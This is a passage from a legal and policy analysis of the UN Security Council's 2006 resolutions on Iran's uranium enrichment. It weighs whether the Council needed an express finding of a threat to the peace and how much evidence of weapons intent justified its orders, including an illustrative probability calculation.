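The two sponsors put the draft aside while they joined China, Germany, Russia and the United States in offering Iran a package of incentives. Work on a resolution resumed in July. According to Security Council Report's *August 2006 Monthly Forecast* (2006), the 20 July version would still have expressed concern about a threat to international peace and security and would have placed the order under both Articles 39 and 40. Negotiators were still arguing over whether to mention an existing threat, whether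 to invoke Chapter VII, and whether the Council should "decide" on the suspension or only "demand" it.

Eleven days later the Council adopted a text that mentioned neither a threat to the peace nor Article 39. The text kept the reference to Chapter VII, through Article 40, but replaced "decides" with "demands". Spies and Burroughs (2006) wrote in *Commentary on Security Council*, on the day of the vote, that Russia had reportedly wanted the reference to Article 39 removed. They also noted that earlier drafts had the Council "mindful" of the threat that Iran's programme presented, whereas in the adopted text it is mindful of its own responsibility. They were slightly wrong to say that the word "decides" appears nowhere, because the Council used it in the last paragraph to keep the matter on its agenda, but no paragraph addressed to Iran contains it.

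On Iran, Bolton had first asked the Council to find a threat to the peace. By 25 July, in *Remarks on Iran* (2006), he asked only that the suspension be mandatory and that sanctions follow if Iran refused. Spies and Burroughs quote another remark, which they date to the same day, that a resolution does not need an "abbra cadabra" to be binding. He said a set formula might be good practice but was not required. Less than two weeks earlier, while pressing for a Chapter VII resolution on North Korea's missile tests, he had called threats to and breaches of the peace the Council's "basic jurisdiction" in *Remarks on the Draft Resolution on North Korea* (2006). The two positions are compatible, since the Council can need jurisdiction without having to state it in the resolution.

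The Council kept the same compromise in December. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2006) explains that the draft of resolution 1737 left out the threat statement partly to match resolution 1696. The omission also addressed Russia's concern that someone might read the resolution as authorizing wider measures under Chapter VII. The drafters instead cited Article 41, which covers only measures short of force. In the UN Security Council's record of the December meeting (2006), Russia's representative stressed that the measures fell under that article and did not permit the use of force.

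### What the Council wrote about other cases

The Council already had suitable wording for finding a threat to the peace. On 31 January 1992, after a meeting of heads of state and government, its president declared on its behalf that the proliferation of all weapons of mass destruction was a threat to international peace and security. The Council repeated the statement in resolution 1540 (2004), which obliges every state to keep such weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups, and in two resolutions on North Korea adopted within three months of the July order to Iran.

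| Text | Subject | Statement about a threat | Power named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential statement, January 1992 | Proliferation in general | Proliferation is a threat | None |
| Resolution 1540, April 2004 | Weapons and non-state groups | Proliferation is a threat | Chapter VII |
| Resolution 1695, 15 July 2006 | North Korean missile launches | Proliferation is a threat | No Chapter VII power |
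| Resolution 1696, 31 July 2006 | Iranian enrichment | None | Article 40 |
| Resolution 1718, 14 October 2006 | North Korean nuclear test | Proliferation is a threat, and so is this situation | Chapter VII, with measures under Article 41 |
| Resolution 1737, 23 December 2006 | Iranian enrichment | None | Article 41 |

In resolution 1695, adopted in July, the UN Security Council reaffirmed that proliferation is a threat, but it did not invoke Chapter VII. Sixteen days later, in a second July resolution, it invoked Chapter VII against Iran but omitted the statement about proliferation. The same fifteen governments negotiated both texts, so the omission can hardly have been an oversight.

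*United Nations Security Council Resolution 1718(2006) Concerning the Nuclear Test* (2006), adopted in October, includes the general statement about proliferation in its preamble. There the Council also expressed the "gravest concern" at North Korea's claim to have tested a weapon, and it then determined that there was "a clear threat to international peace and security". North Korea had announced a nuclear explosion, so nobody had to infer what its programme was for. Russia and China accepted the word "threat" in that case but resisted it for Iran two months later, which suggests that they objected to the evidence and the possible consequences rather than to the word.

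The general statements that proliferation is a threat do not supply the missing finding for Iran. Together with the proliferation risks presented by Iran's programme, they show only that the programme presents a risk of something that would be a threat. If the general statements were enough by themselves, the specific determination in resolution 1718 would also have been unnecessary.

Resolution 1540 is also poor support for ordering a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to stop enriching uranium. When the UN Security Council extended it in resolution 1673, in April 2006, the Council reaffirmed that nothing in 1540 altered the rights and obligations of the treaty's parties or the responsibilities of the IAEA.

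### An implied finding

Article 39 requires the Council to determine that a threat exists but does not prescribe particular wording. In both resolutions the Council cited Chapter VII, whose title refers to threats to the peace, breaches of the peace and acts of aggression, and used powers under that chapter. Nobody suggested that Iran had breached the peace or committed aggression, so on this view the Council must have judged that there was a threat.

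British diplomats had made the same argument about Kosovo. In March 1998 the Council imposed an arms embargo on Yugoslavia, in resolution 1160, without stating that it had found a threat to the peace. The British representative said the Council's use of Chapter VII meant that it considered the situation a threat. Security Council Report gave this approach some support in a 2008 study, which concluded that the Council need not mention Chapter VII to use the powers it grants. Readers have to work out what the Council intended. If the Council can leave out the chapter, it can presumably leave out the finding too.

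In the Carnegie commentary, Reed went further. She observed that the Charter leaves it to the Council to determine a threat, and wrote that this is "exactly what it did by penning Resolution 1696", but she did not point to any words in the resolution that make the determination. Also, if adopting a measure is enough to show that the Council found a threat, the Council meets the condition every time it adopts one, and the words "shall determine" have no effect.

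The drafting history is a more serious difficulty. The lawyer Tyler Cullis discussed it in the comments on an essay by the physicist Yousaf Butt, published on the blog Arms Control Law. Butt's *Reforming UN Security Council Nuclear Sanctions Practice* quotes at length from Cullis's own essay on the subject. According to Cullis, Russia and China had threatened to veto resolution 1160 if it contained an express finding of a threat to the peace. He thought good-faith interpretation ruled out reading into a text a finding that two members with vetoes had refused to accept. He believed the same thing had happened with Iran, though he conceded that the consultations were closed and that he was relying on a widely shared belief. Security Council Report's accounts from 2006 confirm the dispute over the wording. They also give Russia's reason, which weakens Cullis's argument.

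Russia said it feared that others would use the words to justify force. A government can think a situation grave enough for Chapter VII and still reject wording it expects others to misuse. The March compromise also shows that the members were willing to leave a finding implicit when they could not agree to state it. Butt, who is not a lawyer, argued more bluntly that if Russia and China rejected the premise of Chapter VII, they should not have agreed to act under it. The omission is therefore better evidence that the Council was unwilling to declare a threat than that it thought there was none.

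But a tacit finding does not state what the threat was, and the members who spoke after the July vote described no common threat. Bolton told the Council that Iran's pursuit of nuclear weapons was "a direct threat". Jones Parry, for the United Kingdom, spoke of concealment and of the know-how Iran would gain from continued research. Churkin, for Russia, described the suspension as an interim measure to help clear up open questions and restore trust. Liu Zhenmin, for China, blamed the impasse on a lack of trust among the main parties.

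### A provisional measure that needs no finding

Another possibility is that the July order did not require a threat determination because the Council made it under Article 40. Wood and Sthoeger (2022), in *The Security Council and Measures Not Involving the Use of Force*, point out that the Charter requires a determination for measures under Articles 41 and 42 but does not specify whether provisional measures under Article 40 also require one.

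Article 40 lets the Council call for provisional measures before it recommends or decides on a response, but the text is unclear on whether the Council must first determine that there is a threat. The article's purpose gives some support to the view that it need not. Provisional measures are for the time before the Council has made up its mind, and determining that there is a threat would already settle much of what it has to decide.

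The evidence from 1945 favours the stricter reading. Wood and Sthoeger recount that the drafters of the Charter intended the determination to come first. The Drafting Committee at San Francisco expected the Council to use provisional measures against threats to the peace, and Articles 41 and 42 only against an actual breach of the peace or act of aggression. The Council has never kept to that division, but the division explains why Article 40 comes where it does.

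In 1946 a Security Council sub-committee on Franco's Spain reported that the regime's activities were not an existing threat to the peace, and concluded that the Council therefore had no jurisdiction to order enforcement measures under Article 40 or Article 42. In 1947, during the fighting in Indonesia, Belgium argued that the Council could not apply Article 40 without a determination under Article 39.

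Later resolutions that named Article 40 followed this rule. In 1948 the Council found that the situation in Palestine was a threat to the peace before it ordered a ceasefire there. It found a breach of the peace in 1987, when it demanded that Iran and Iraq stop fighting, and again in 1990, when it demanded that Iraq leave Kuwait. It cited Articles 39 and 40 in both resolutions. The July 2006 draft on Iran followed the same model until negotiators removed Article 39.

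Wood and Sthoeger also found possible exceptions. During the 1965 war between India and Pakistan, the Council demanded a ceasefire and a withdrawal of troops without making a determination. In June 1967 it demanded a ceasefire between Israel and its neighbours and called the war only a "menacing situation". They suggest one could argue that in both cases the Council made the determination implicitly, or that it was acting under Chapter VI, which deals with the peaceful settlement of disputes.

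Neither war is a strong precedent for Iran. Armies were fighting, so the breach of the peace was obvious and the Council lost little by not naming it. In Iran's case, the dispute was about whether there was any threat at all. Chapter VI does not explain the missing finding either, because the Council expressly cited Article 40 of Chapter VII.

Wood and Sthoeger conclude that the Council "can and should" use its Chapter VII powers only after making a determination. The phrase combines a limit on the Council's power ("can") with a point of good practice ("should"). The difference is decisive for Iran, because if a determination is only good practice, resolution 1696 is badly drafted but valid. Wood and Sthoeger treat the Iran resolutions as another possible exception and allow that the Council may have made the determination implicitly, but they do not say what would follow if it did not.

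Spies and Burroughs suggested that Resolution 1696 might be "a sort of bridge" between Chapters VI and VII. Under Chapter VI, the Council may recommend ways to settle a situation that is likely to endanger peace if it continues. The resolution resembles such a recommendation because it emphasises negotiation and does not find a threat, but it also imposes a requirement and points towards sanctions, as a Chapter VII measure would. Spies and Burroughs noted that Article 25, under which members agree to carry out the Council's decisions, might allow the Council to bind states without finding a threat. Security Council Report's 2008 study reached the same conclusion about the Council's general powers, and Russia and China had argued much the same in May. But the Council cited Article 40 to make the suspension mandatory, so the Article 25 argument replaces the Council's chosen legal basis with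 one it did not mention.

The suggestion also came five months before the December sanctions. Whatever Article 40 allows, it cannot support those sanctions, because the Council imposed them under Article 41. The need for a determination under Article 41 is not in serious doubt, but the Council still did not state one.

Defending resolution 1737 without an implied finding therefore requires arguing that the law has changed. In a leading commentary on the Charter, Nico Krisch saw the Iran resolutions as signs of a new practice. According to Cullis's summary, Krisch thought Russia and China were trying to separate sanctions from force, so that the Council would need an express determination only to authorize force. Practice can change how states read the Charter, as it did when they stopped counting a permanent member's abstention as a veto. But that made it easier for the Council to use powers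 it already had, whereas the change Krisch described would remove a condition that protects the states the Council acts against.

### A legal defect

If the Council needed a finding and made none, it acted beyond its powers, or *ultra vires*. Cullis thought that measures without a finding were arguably *ultra vires*. He compared the Iran texts with the 2011 resolution on Libya and inferred that the Council had avoided the usual formula because its members disagreed about what the situation was. Daniel Joyner, the law professor who hosted the discussion, wrote that Cullis's essay had persuaded him that the question had more substance than he had thought. He recommended a full law review article but offered no argument of his own. Wood and Sthoeger later cited a 2017 work by Joyner to support the view that the suspension was binding.

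Iran argued on different grounds that the Council had no legal basis for acting. Zarif said that a peaceful programme was no threat to international peace and security, so a finding of a threat would have been false. He did not complain that the Council had left out such a finding. He also objected that the order violated the nuclear treaty and that the Council had voted before hearing Iran, but neither complaint depends on Article 39.

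Cullis himself accepted that the Council had full authority to declare Iran's programme a threat. On that view, it could have repaired the defect with one sentence, but the sentence was missing because a permanent member would not accept it. The Council may have had the legal power to make the finding but not the votes, in which case the omission was more than a technicality.

The main obstacle to treating the orders as void is how other states acted. Russia and China had the strongest reasons to point out the missing finding, yet both voted for the orders and called on Iran to comply. The Council built further sanctions on the first two resolutions. Resolution 2231, which it adopted in 2015 to carry out the nuclear deal, provided for Iran's release from its obligations under resolution 1696. Wood and Sthoeger cite this as evidence that the obligations were real. By accepting the deal, Iran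 did not concede that the orders were lawful, since a government can bargain over an order it considers unlawful. But it is hard to argue that the orders never had legal force when nearly every other government acted as though they did.

An implied finding fits this record best of the three explanations. It requires neither a new rule for sanctions nor the conclusion that the measures governments enforced for nine years had no legal force. But the finding has to rest on the preambles, which mention only risks, gaps in knowledge and disobedience.

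### Whether a risk can be a threat

Article 39 lists threats to the peace separately from breaches of the peace, so the Council does not have to wait for harm. A threat concerns something that may happen, and in that sense every threat is a risk. Jones Parry relied on this reasoning when he told the Council that research would teach Iran how to make material for weapons, and that this was "not a risk that we can afford to take". France, the United Kingdom and the United States also argued that delay could take the dispute past a point of no return, as might already have happened with North Korea.

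The Charter does, however, require a threat to the peace to be more than a possible danger. Chapter VI covers situations that are likely to endanger peace, and under it the Council may recommend solutions but not enforce them. If a possible danger were enough for Chapter VII, the Council could impose sanctions wherever it can now only advise, and the division between the two chapters would lose its purpose.

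Before its enrichment could lead to any harm, Iran would have had to master the process, produce enough highly enriched uranium, decide to build a weapon and succeed in building one. Spies and Burroughs saw no basis for a threat finding because experts put Iran several years from having enough material for one bomb and probably at least a decade from an arsenal. These estimates show that the danger was not imminent, but Article 39 does not require imminence. A slow danger can justify early action if the chance to prevent it will soon be gone, which was the Western argument. To answer it, Spies and Burroughs would have had to show that the Council could safely wait.

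An unanswered question is further from a threat to the peace than a risk is. The preambles describe gaps in what the inspectors knew, and a state can leave inspectors in doubt without endangering anyone. The doubt becomes dangerous only when there is some reason to fear the answer. For Iran, the reasons were the Board's findings of concealment and the kind of work Iran had concealed.

The Council had once treated a state's failure to satisfy it as a threat in itself. In resolution 748 (1992), it determined that Libya's failure to show by concrete actions that it had renounced terrorism, including its failure to respond fully to earlier requests over the bombing of two airliners, was a threat to international peace and security. The Council could have made a similar finding about Iran in December 2006, when Iran had ignored both a request and an order. But the Libyan case involved attacks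 that had already killed hundreds of people, while the concern about Iran was a weapon that might not exist.

Treating disobedience to the Council as itself a threat also risks circularity, as Butt noticed. The Council could take up a small matter, issue a demand under Article 40, treat the refusal as grounds for sanctions under Article 41, and so create its own jurisdiction. Resolution 1737 comes close to this, because Iran's failure to comply with resolution 1696 is the main new fact in its preamble. The sequence is sound only if the Council already had a threat, or a lawful substitute for one, in July.

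Courts have given the Council wide latitude to decide what counts as a threat to the peace. The leading decision is *Prosecutor v. Tadić* (1995), from the appeals chamber of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The defendant, Duško Tadić, had argued that the Council had no power to create the court that was trying him. The judges called a threat to the peace "more of a political concept" than a legal one, but held that the Council's discretion to find one was not "totally unfettered". At the least, the Council had to stay within the Purposes and Principles of the Charter. The judges did not need to say where that limit lay, because the war in Yugoslavia was a threat to the peace under any definition.

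Wood and Sthoeger quote another passage from the decision, in which the judges explained that the Council also has a wide choice of measures because the choice "involves political evaluation of highly complex and dynamic situations". Wood and Sthoeger note that the UN tribunal for Rwanda went further in 1997, when it held that courts cannot review the Council's assessment of whether a threat exists because judges cannot weigh the political and social factors objectively. Neither tribunal considered a case in which the danger itself was in doubt, and neither could have heard a complaint from Iran.

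Because courts review it so little, the meaning of "threat to the peace" depends largely on how the permanent members use the term. Tamsin Paige's *Petulant and Contrary* (2019) examines how each of the five has approached it. Zarif thought they used it to serve their own interests. He reminded the Council that in October 1951 the United Kingdom, with American and French support, had submitted a draft resolution that treated Iran's nationalisation of its oil industry as a threat to international peace and security. He said the same governments saw no threat in 1980, when Iraq invaded Iran and occupied 30,000 square kilometres of its territory. Butt complained similarly that India, Pakistan and Israel had built nuclear weapons and remained free of Council sanctions, while Iran was under sanctions without having built any.

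These comparisons show that the Council applies the term "threat to the peace" selectively. It may still have been right about Iran, since a body with discretion can overlook one danger and be right about another. But the selectivity makes an unstated finding harder to defend. When the Council declares a threat and says what it consists of, other governments can compare its reasons with its treatment of similar cases. The Iran resolutions referred to "proliferation risks", a description that would fit any country with an enrichment plant and a distrustful neighbour.

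## How much proof of weapons intent the Council had and needed

The Council could leave its reasons vague partly because Article 39 of the Charter does not specify what evidence it needs before it finds a threat, or how confident it must be. The Charter's drafters left the Council free to judge each case because they expected any fixed definition to cause argument and delay. Article 34 lets the Council investigate situations that might endanger peace but does not require it to. In Iran's case, the Council relied on the IAEA's reports and ran no inquiry of its own.

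The Council has not written its own rules to fill the gap. In a thesis on the Council's decisions since 1990, Elgebeily (2014) found that it had never adopted a rule-of-law framework for making them. An opinion article in The National (2026) argues that the Council's use of Article 39 depends on diplomatic alignments and the sequence of events rather than a fixed standard. One of its examples is that the Council met repeatedly over the 2025 strikes on Iranian nuclear sites and the wider war that began in February 2026, and reached different outcomes at different stages.

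Even the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, has no written standard of proof. *Consistency in the ICJ's Approach to the Standard of Proof* (2022) describes the Court's practice as highly flexible. Bills contrasts the "conclusive" or "fully conclusive" proof the Court has required for grave allegations with the "sufficient" evidence it accepts in other cases. A secret nuclear weapons programme is a grave allegation, so a judge might have wanted fully conclusive proof to find that Iran had one. But the Court decides whether a state has broken the law, while the Council can act to head off a danger without accusing anyone of a breach. How much proof the Council needed in 2006 therefore depends on what its members were claiming.

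### What members said they were acting on

The United States made the strongest claim when Bolton told the Council in July 2006 that Iran was "continuing its pursuit of nuclear weapons". He offered no evidence for this at the meeting, but it was his government's official view. Treverton (2013), in *The 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iran’s Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities*, a case study published by the CIA, reproduces the American intelligence agencies' May 2005 judgment, held with "high confidence", that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons.

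Jones Parry claimed less, citing Iran's concealment and unanswered questions. According to the UN Security Council record of the July meeting, he also said Iran had been given many opportunities to show that it did not intend to develop weapons, which put the burden of proof on Iran. Russia and China spoke of restoring trust and did not accuse Iran of seeking a bomb. Qatar voted against the resolution but said it was legitimate to ask Iran to address concerns about its programme. It wanted a few more days to find out Iran's "real intentions".

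By December the American wording had changed slightly. According to the record of the UN Security Council's *5612th meeting* (2006), the American representative, Alejandro Wolff, called Iran's pursuit of a nuclear weapons "capability" a grave threat. Pursuit of a capability is much easier to show than a decision to build weapons. But Wolff also urged Iran to abandon "the pursuit of nuclear weapons", as if the two were the same.

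France's representative pointed to the programme itself, saying that enrichment, reprocessing and heavy-water work had no "credible civilian application in Iran today". This was the best evidence of purpose offered at either meeting, since Iran did not yet have a working power reactor to fuel. It was not conclusive, though, because a country that wants to make its own fuel has to start building the plant years before it needs the fuel.

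Qatar told the Council that it had "no suspicions" about the sincerity of Iran's peaceful intentions, then voted for the December sanctions, giving the safety of Iran's nuclear facilities as its reason. Argentina, which also voted in favour, said it was confident that Iran's programme would be exclusively peaceful in future. Members can vote for a resolution without sharing a view of the facts, so the unanimous vote does not show that all fifteen governments thought Iran wanted a bomb. They could, however, agree that Iran had not done what the IAEA Board and the Council had asked.

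### The American estimate of 2007

In late 2006, American intelligence agencies began a new National Intelligence Estimate on Iran, a joint assessment that all of them review line by line. Treverton recounts that the draft of June 2007 largely repeated the 2005 conclusion that Iran was seeking nuclear weapons. New intelligence then led the analysts to start again. They spent months checking the intelligence, partly because they feared Iran had planted it. The finished estimate ran to 140 pages with 1,500 source notes.

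The government published the main conclusions on 3 December 2007. The first, judged with high confidence, was that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in the autumn of 2003. A footnote defined "nuclear weapons program" as weapon design and secret work on conversion and enrichment. This definition did not include the declared enrichment that the Council had ordered Iran to suspend.

The analysts also had high confidence that Iranian military organisations had been working on nuclear weapons under government direction until the halt. They had moderate confidence that Iran had not restarted the programme by mid-2007, but did not know whether it then intended to develop weapons. They had moderate-to-high confidence that it was at least keeping the option open.

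If the estimate was right, Bolton was wrong about July 2006, because the organised weapons work had stopped almost three years earlier. Jones Parry's more cautious position holds up better, because Iran had concealed a real weapons effort and his government was right that the concealment raised questions about purpose. But the concealment was weak evidence of what Iran was doing when the Council voted.

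The estimate did not remove the main reason for stopping enrichment. Treverton points out that the time Iran needed for a bomb depended on how quickly it could accumulate fissile material, since weapon design was comparatively well understood. The analysts thought Iran could have enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon by late 2009 at the earliest, but considered this very unlikely. They thought 2010 to 2015 more probable. They were also unsure they would quickly detect a restart of the weapons work.

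Some of their other judgments bear on how much a suspension order could achieve. They believed Iran had halted its weapons work mainly because of international scrutiny and pressure, which suggests pressure could work again. Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, thought the American invasion of Iraq was a more likely explanation. The analysts also judged, with moderate confidence, that Iran would probably make bomb material at secret sites rather than declared ones. If so, suspending work at Natanz would have stopped Iran from gaining experience with centrifuges but not closed the most likely route to a weapon.

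According to Treverton, senior intelligence officials repeated the estimate's main findings many times up to early 2012, and new information tended to confirm them.

### More sanctions in March 2008

President George W. Bush complained that the estimate had weakened support for new sanctions among the Europeans, Russians and Chinese. The Council still adopted resolution 1803 three months later, by 14 votes to none, with Indonesia abstaining. UN News' *Security Council will not endorse use of force to deal with Iran* (2008) lists inspections of suspect cargo, closer monitoring of banks, and wider travel bans and asset freezes among the resolution's measures.

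The Council's reasons had little to do with whether Iran was designing a weapon. The UN's meeting summary (2008) cites Iran's refusal to suspend enrichment and heavy-water work, which three earlier resolutions had required, and its dispute with the IAEA over the agency's right to verify design information. Churkin told reporters that the resolution was necessary because Iran had not complied with the Council's earlier demands. The Arms Control Association notes that ElBaradei had reported on 22 February that Iran was cooperating more but had not yet answered inspectors' questions about suspected weapons work.

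The Council had never said that Iran had an active weapons programme, so it did not have to change course when an American intelligence estimate concluded that the programme had stopped. The estimate also described a past weapons effort that Iran denied, which gave the Council a new reason to keep asking questions.

But the consistency worked against Iran, because the Council toughened the sanctions even though the best available evidence about Iran's current weapons work had shifted sharply in its favour. If new evidence about intent makes no difference to the sanctions, a state has to obey the order and satisfy the inspectors to escape them, even if it can show that it has no weapons programme.

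### The IAEA's final assessment

The IAEA did not complete its account of the suspected weapons work until December 2015. Its *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (GOV/2015/68; IAEA, 2015) concluded that Iran had made a coordinated effort relevant to developing a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003, and that some activities continued later without that coordination. It found that none of the work had gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of some relevant skills. The agency had no credible indications of such work after 2009, or of any diversion of nuclear material connected with it.

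This broadly agrees with the American estimate, but one finding is worse for Iran. The agency assessed that Iran had made computer models of a nuclear explosive device before 2004 and again between 2005 and 2009, a period that includes the Council's first three years of resolutions. It described the calculations as incomplete and fragmented, so they are not enough to support Bolton's claim, but they mean that weapons-related work had not entirely stopped when he made it.

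Other suspicions from 2006 were not confirmed. The agency found no sign that Iran had done work traceable to the 15-page document on shaping uranium metal, which Heinonen had described to the Board that January. It also found no undeclared fuel cycle beyond the activities Iran had belatedly admitted.

The agency could not settle every question, even after years of work. Iran said it had developed fast-acting detonators, which a nuclear weapon needs, to prevent accidents with conventional explosives. It listed five such accidents, but the agency found that they did not fit the detonator programme's dates and were unrelated to it. Iran later listed six more, at least one of which did not appear to involve a detonator. The agency acknowledged that these detonators also have a growing number of civilian and conventional military uses.

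The evidence from Parchin, a military complex, was harder still to recover. The agency had information that Iran had installed a large cylinder there in 2000 for explosives tests. After inspectors asked to visit in February 2012, satellite images showed people altering the main building, demolishing five other structures and scraping the ground. When the agency's director general finally entered the building in September 2015, the cylinder was not there. The samples did not support Iran's claim that it had always used the building to store chemicals for explosives, but the agency still could not establish what had happened at the site. It assessed that the alterations had "seriously undermined" its ability to verify.

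World Nuclear News' *IAEA adopts final assessment on Iranian nuclear program* (2015) reports that the Board then adopted a resolution on the findings. Waiting for these findings before acting would have delayed the Council by more than nine years and still left it with an incomplete answer.

In 2025, inspectors again had evidence of broken safeguards but no proof of weapons intent. Days after the Board found Iran in non-compliance that June, Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, told CNN that it had no proof of a systematic effort to build a nuclear weapon. His statement described what inspectors knew at the time, and it is weaker evidence about later events because Iran has since refused to let them into the bombed facilities.

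### Iraq and the danger of old evidence

Iraq had also hidden nuclear work from inspectors, and the Council ordered it to stop too. In resolution 707, adopted in August 1991 and quoted in a research note from the Washington Institute, the Council demanded full disclosure of Iraq's weapons programmes and a halt to "all nuclear activities of any kind", citing Iraq's repeated failures to disclose information among its reasons. The order resembles the one to Iran, but the Council had much stronger evidence in 1991, since inspectors were uncovering an actual weapons programme in a country that had just invaded its neighbour.

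By 2002, American intelligence agencies believed that Iraq again had substantial weapons of mass destruction, and their October estimate saying so became a central argument for war. The invading forces found no such weapons. Treverton quotes a presidential commission's finding that the agencies were "dead wrong in almost all" of their judgments about them. A Senate committee found that the CIA's leaders had not encouraged analysts to challenge their assumptions and had not told policymakers how weak the information was.

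According to a 2007 Carnegie Endowment analysis, the Iraq estimate made the mistake of assuming what Iraq intended and then interpreting its capabilities to match. For example, a factory that could have made either fertiliser or chemical weapons looks sinister to an analyst who has already decided what its owner wants. The 2007 estimate on Iran stated explicitly that it did not assume Iran intended to acquire nuclear weapons.

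Iraq and Iran had each concealed weapons work, and other governments continued to treat that history as evidence about the present after much or all of the work had stopped. In December 2006, Zarif opposed sanctions by reading the Council a warning that ElBaradei had drawn from Iraq: "we really need to be very, very careful coming to conclusions". The warning is a better argument against using force, because nobody can reverse an invasion if the suspicion proves wrong, whereas a mistaken suspension delays a fuel programme.

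### An illustrative calculation

Stephen Hadley, who was Bush's national security adviser in 2007, later suggested that intelligence analysts should present the likelihood of something together with its consequences. Treverton describes his idea for a chart with each question about Iran sized by its importance to the United States. "Is Iran enriching?" would get a bigger slice than "Is Iran weaponizing?" How sure the Council needed to be likewise depended on the consequences of being wrong in either direction.

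A simple calculation shows how these considerations fit together. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for Iran.

Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a government wants nuclear weapons. If it does, there is a 90 per cent chance that it will conceal sensitive nuclear work. If it does not, there is still a 30 per cent chance, perhaps because it fears that foreign powers will block a lawful programme. Out of 100 such governments, 20 want weapons, and 18 of those conceal their work. Another 24 of the remaining 80 also conceal it. So if inspectors discover concealment, the chance that the government wants weapons is

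P(intent | concealment) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.18 / 0.42 ≈ 43%

The discovery has more than doubled the probability that the government wants a bomb, but that probability is still below 50 percent, so no court would convict on this evidence.

Now suppose that an order to suspend the work costs 1, whatever the government wants. If the government does want weapons, the harm will be 10 unless something stops it, and the order has a 50 per cent chance of doing so. The order is then worth 5 against a government that wants weapons and nothing against one that does not. Writing p for the chance of intent, e for the order's effectiveness, H for the harm and C for the cost, acting pays when

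p × e × H > C, or p > C / (e × H)

With these numbers, the order's expected benefit exceeds its cost only if p is above 1 / (0.5 × 10), or 20 per cent. Before the inspectors found anything, the two would have been just equal. At 43 per cent, the expected benefit is about 2.1, roughly twice the cost. The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as the table shows.

| Assumption changed | Chance of intent | Chance needed to act | Does acting pay? |
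|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 20% | Yes |
| Governments without weapons intent conceal 60% of the time | 27% | 20% | Yes, by less |
| The only evidence is a missing IAEA conclusion, which is 90% likely with intent and 80% without | 22% | 20% | Barely |
| The order costs 3 | 43% | 60% | No |
| The order is 10% effective | 43% | More than 100% | Never |

A case based only on a missing conclusion is close to the one Zarif attacked by pointing out that 45 other countries were in Iran's position. Evidence that also fits so many innocent states hardly changes the probability of weapons intent.

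The result also depends on the starting probability. An analyst who starts at 80 per cent instead of 20 will reach 92 per cent on the same evidence of concealment. The Iraq mistake can happen this way without anyone inventing facts.

If the order is only 10 per cent effective, no level of proof makes it worthwhile, because even if weapons intent were certain, the expected benefit would only equal the drawbacks. At a 43 per cent chance of intent, the order must be more than about 23 per cent effective to be worthwhile.

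Iran's response in 2006 suggests that disobedience was a serious problem. Jones Parry told the Council in December that Iran had stepped up its sensitive work after the July order, and American analysts saw significant progress in installing centrifuges during 2007. An order can still have some effect on a state that disobeys it. The December embargo, for example, was also meant to cut off equipment and materials. But in public, the Council's members spent more time discussing Iran's intentions than whether their order would work.

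The calculation treats intent as a yes-or-no matter, which is probably its least realistic feature. A government may want the ability to build a weapon without having decided to build one, and the 2007 estimate attributed something like this to Iran. Wanting the option is much more likely than a firm decision to build, but the expected harm is lower because the government may never use the option. Combining the higher probability with the full harm of a bomb overstates the case for acting.

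### Whether a low standard is fair

Governments that supported the orders stressed how limited they were. In December France described the sanctions as "proportionate and reversible", and China called them "limited and reversible". Acting on weak evidence does less damage if the measure is limited and the Council can undo it. But no later resolution could take away the knowledge Iran's engineers would gain from enriching uranium.

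The argument is weaker if the suspension lasts a long time. Iran had already suspended enrichment voluntarily for about two years, and Zarif complained that the European negotiators had answered its proposals by telling it to continue the suspension. If the burden of 1 in the example is for one year, the burden for three years is 3. A 43 per cent chance of intent is then no longer enough, unless the protection grows too. An order that is easy to justify for a few months may therefore need better evidence to continue, so the case for imposing it depends partly on the terms for ending it.

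A better argument for a low standard is that the suspected state controls the evidence. Only Iran could open its military workshops, produce its purchasing records and let its scientists speak to inspectors. If the Council needed conclusive proof, a state could protect itself by destroying whatever inspectors asked to see. Iran's work at Parchin shows this is a practical concern, although the work took place years after the first orders.

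One objection is that a state cannot prove a negative. Zarif told the Council in July that Iran had accepted more than 2,000 inspector-days of scrutiny in three years, handed over more than 1,000 pages of declarations and granted over 53 visits under the Additional Protocol. Inspectors still could not conclude that there was nothing left to find. Iraq was in a worse position in 2003, because it could not hand over weapons it did not have. The objection is less persuasive when inspectors ask for a particular document, person or building, as they often did in Iran, because a government can meet such a request without proving that nothing is hidden anywhere in its territory.

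Zarif also attacked the accusers' record of judging intentions, saying their "intentionometer" suffered from "chronic malfunction". In 1992 Robert Gates, then head of the CIA, told Congress that Iran was trying to acquire a nuclear weapons capability but was unlikely to achieve it before 2000. According to a draft intelligence estimate later that year, Iran could develop a weapon by 2000. Zarif said that by 2006 the same agencies were predicting that Iran would not develop one before 2015.

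These forecasts give more reason to distrust American dates than American judgments of intent. The 2007 estimate concluded that Iran had made a considerable effort to develop nuclear weapons from at least the late 1980s until 2003. By that account, Gates was broadly right about Iran's aims. The later evidence makes Zarif's assurance to the Council that Iran had categorically rejected nuclear weapons less credible.

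Zarif's complaint that the accusers had an interest in the outcome was stronger. He quoted an American paper of October 2004, circulated while European governments were negotiating with Iran, which noted that the Council could legally make Iran stop enriching. He also quoted a British official's letter of March 2006, which proposed making the voluntary suspension mandatory to "remove one of the Iranian arguments". Both governments had evidently chosen their remedy well before the July vote. He also reminded the Council that the IAEA had called parts of an American congressional staff report on Iran "outrageous and dishonest".

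Accusers with a stake in the outcome can still be right, and the finding of concealment did not depend on trusting them. The evidence about weapons work relied more on trust, because much of what the IAEA assessed in 2015 came from member states and the agency could check only some of it. The agency confirmed that two workshops named in the documents existed and matched their descriptions. Iran confirmed that a foreign weapons expert had been in the country between 1996 and 2001, but said he had worked on nanodiamonds. On closer examination, the agency decided that one piece of evidence about a device for triggering a nuclear explosion was weaker than it had thought.

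## Ordering a provisional suspension and setting the terms for ending it

The Council used Article 40 of the Charter against Iran in July 2006. The article suits limited orders, which are the easiest to defend on weak evidence. Measures under it must aim to prevent an "aggravation of the situation" without prejudicing the parties' rights, and lawyers infer from the word "provisional" that they must also be temporary. The July order met these conditions only in part, and in December the Council moved to Article 41, which does not contain them.

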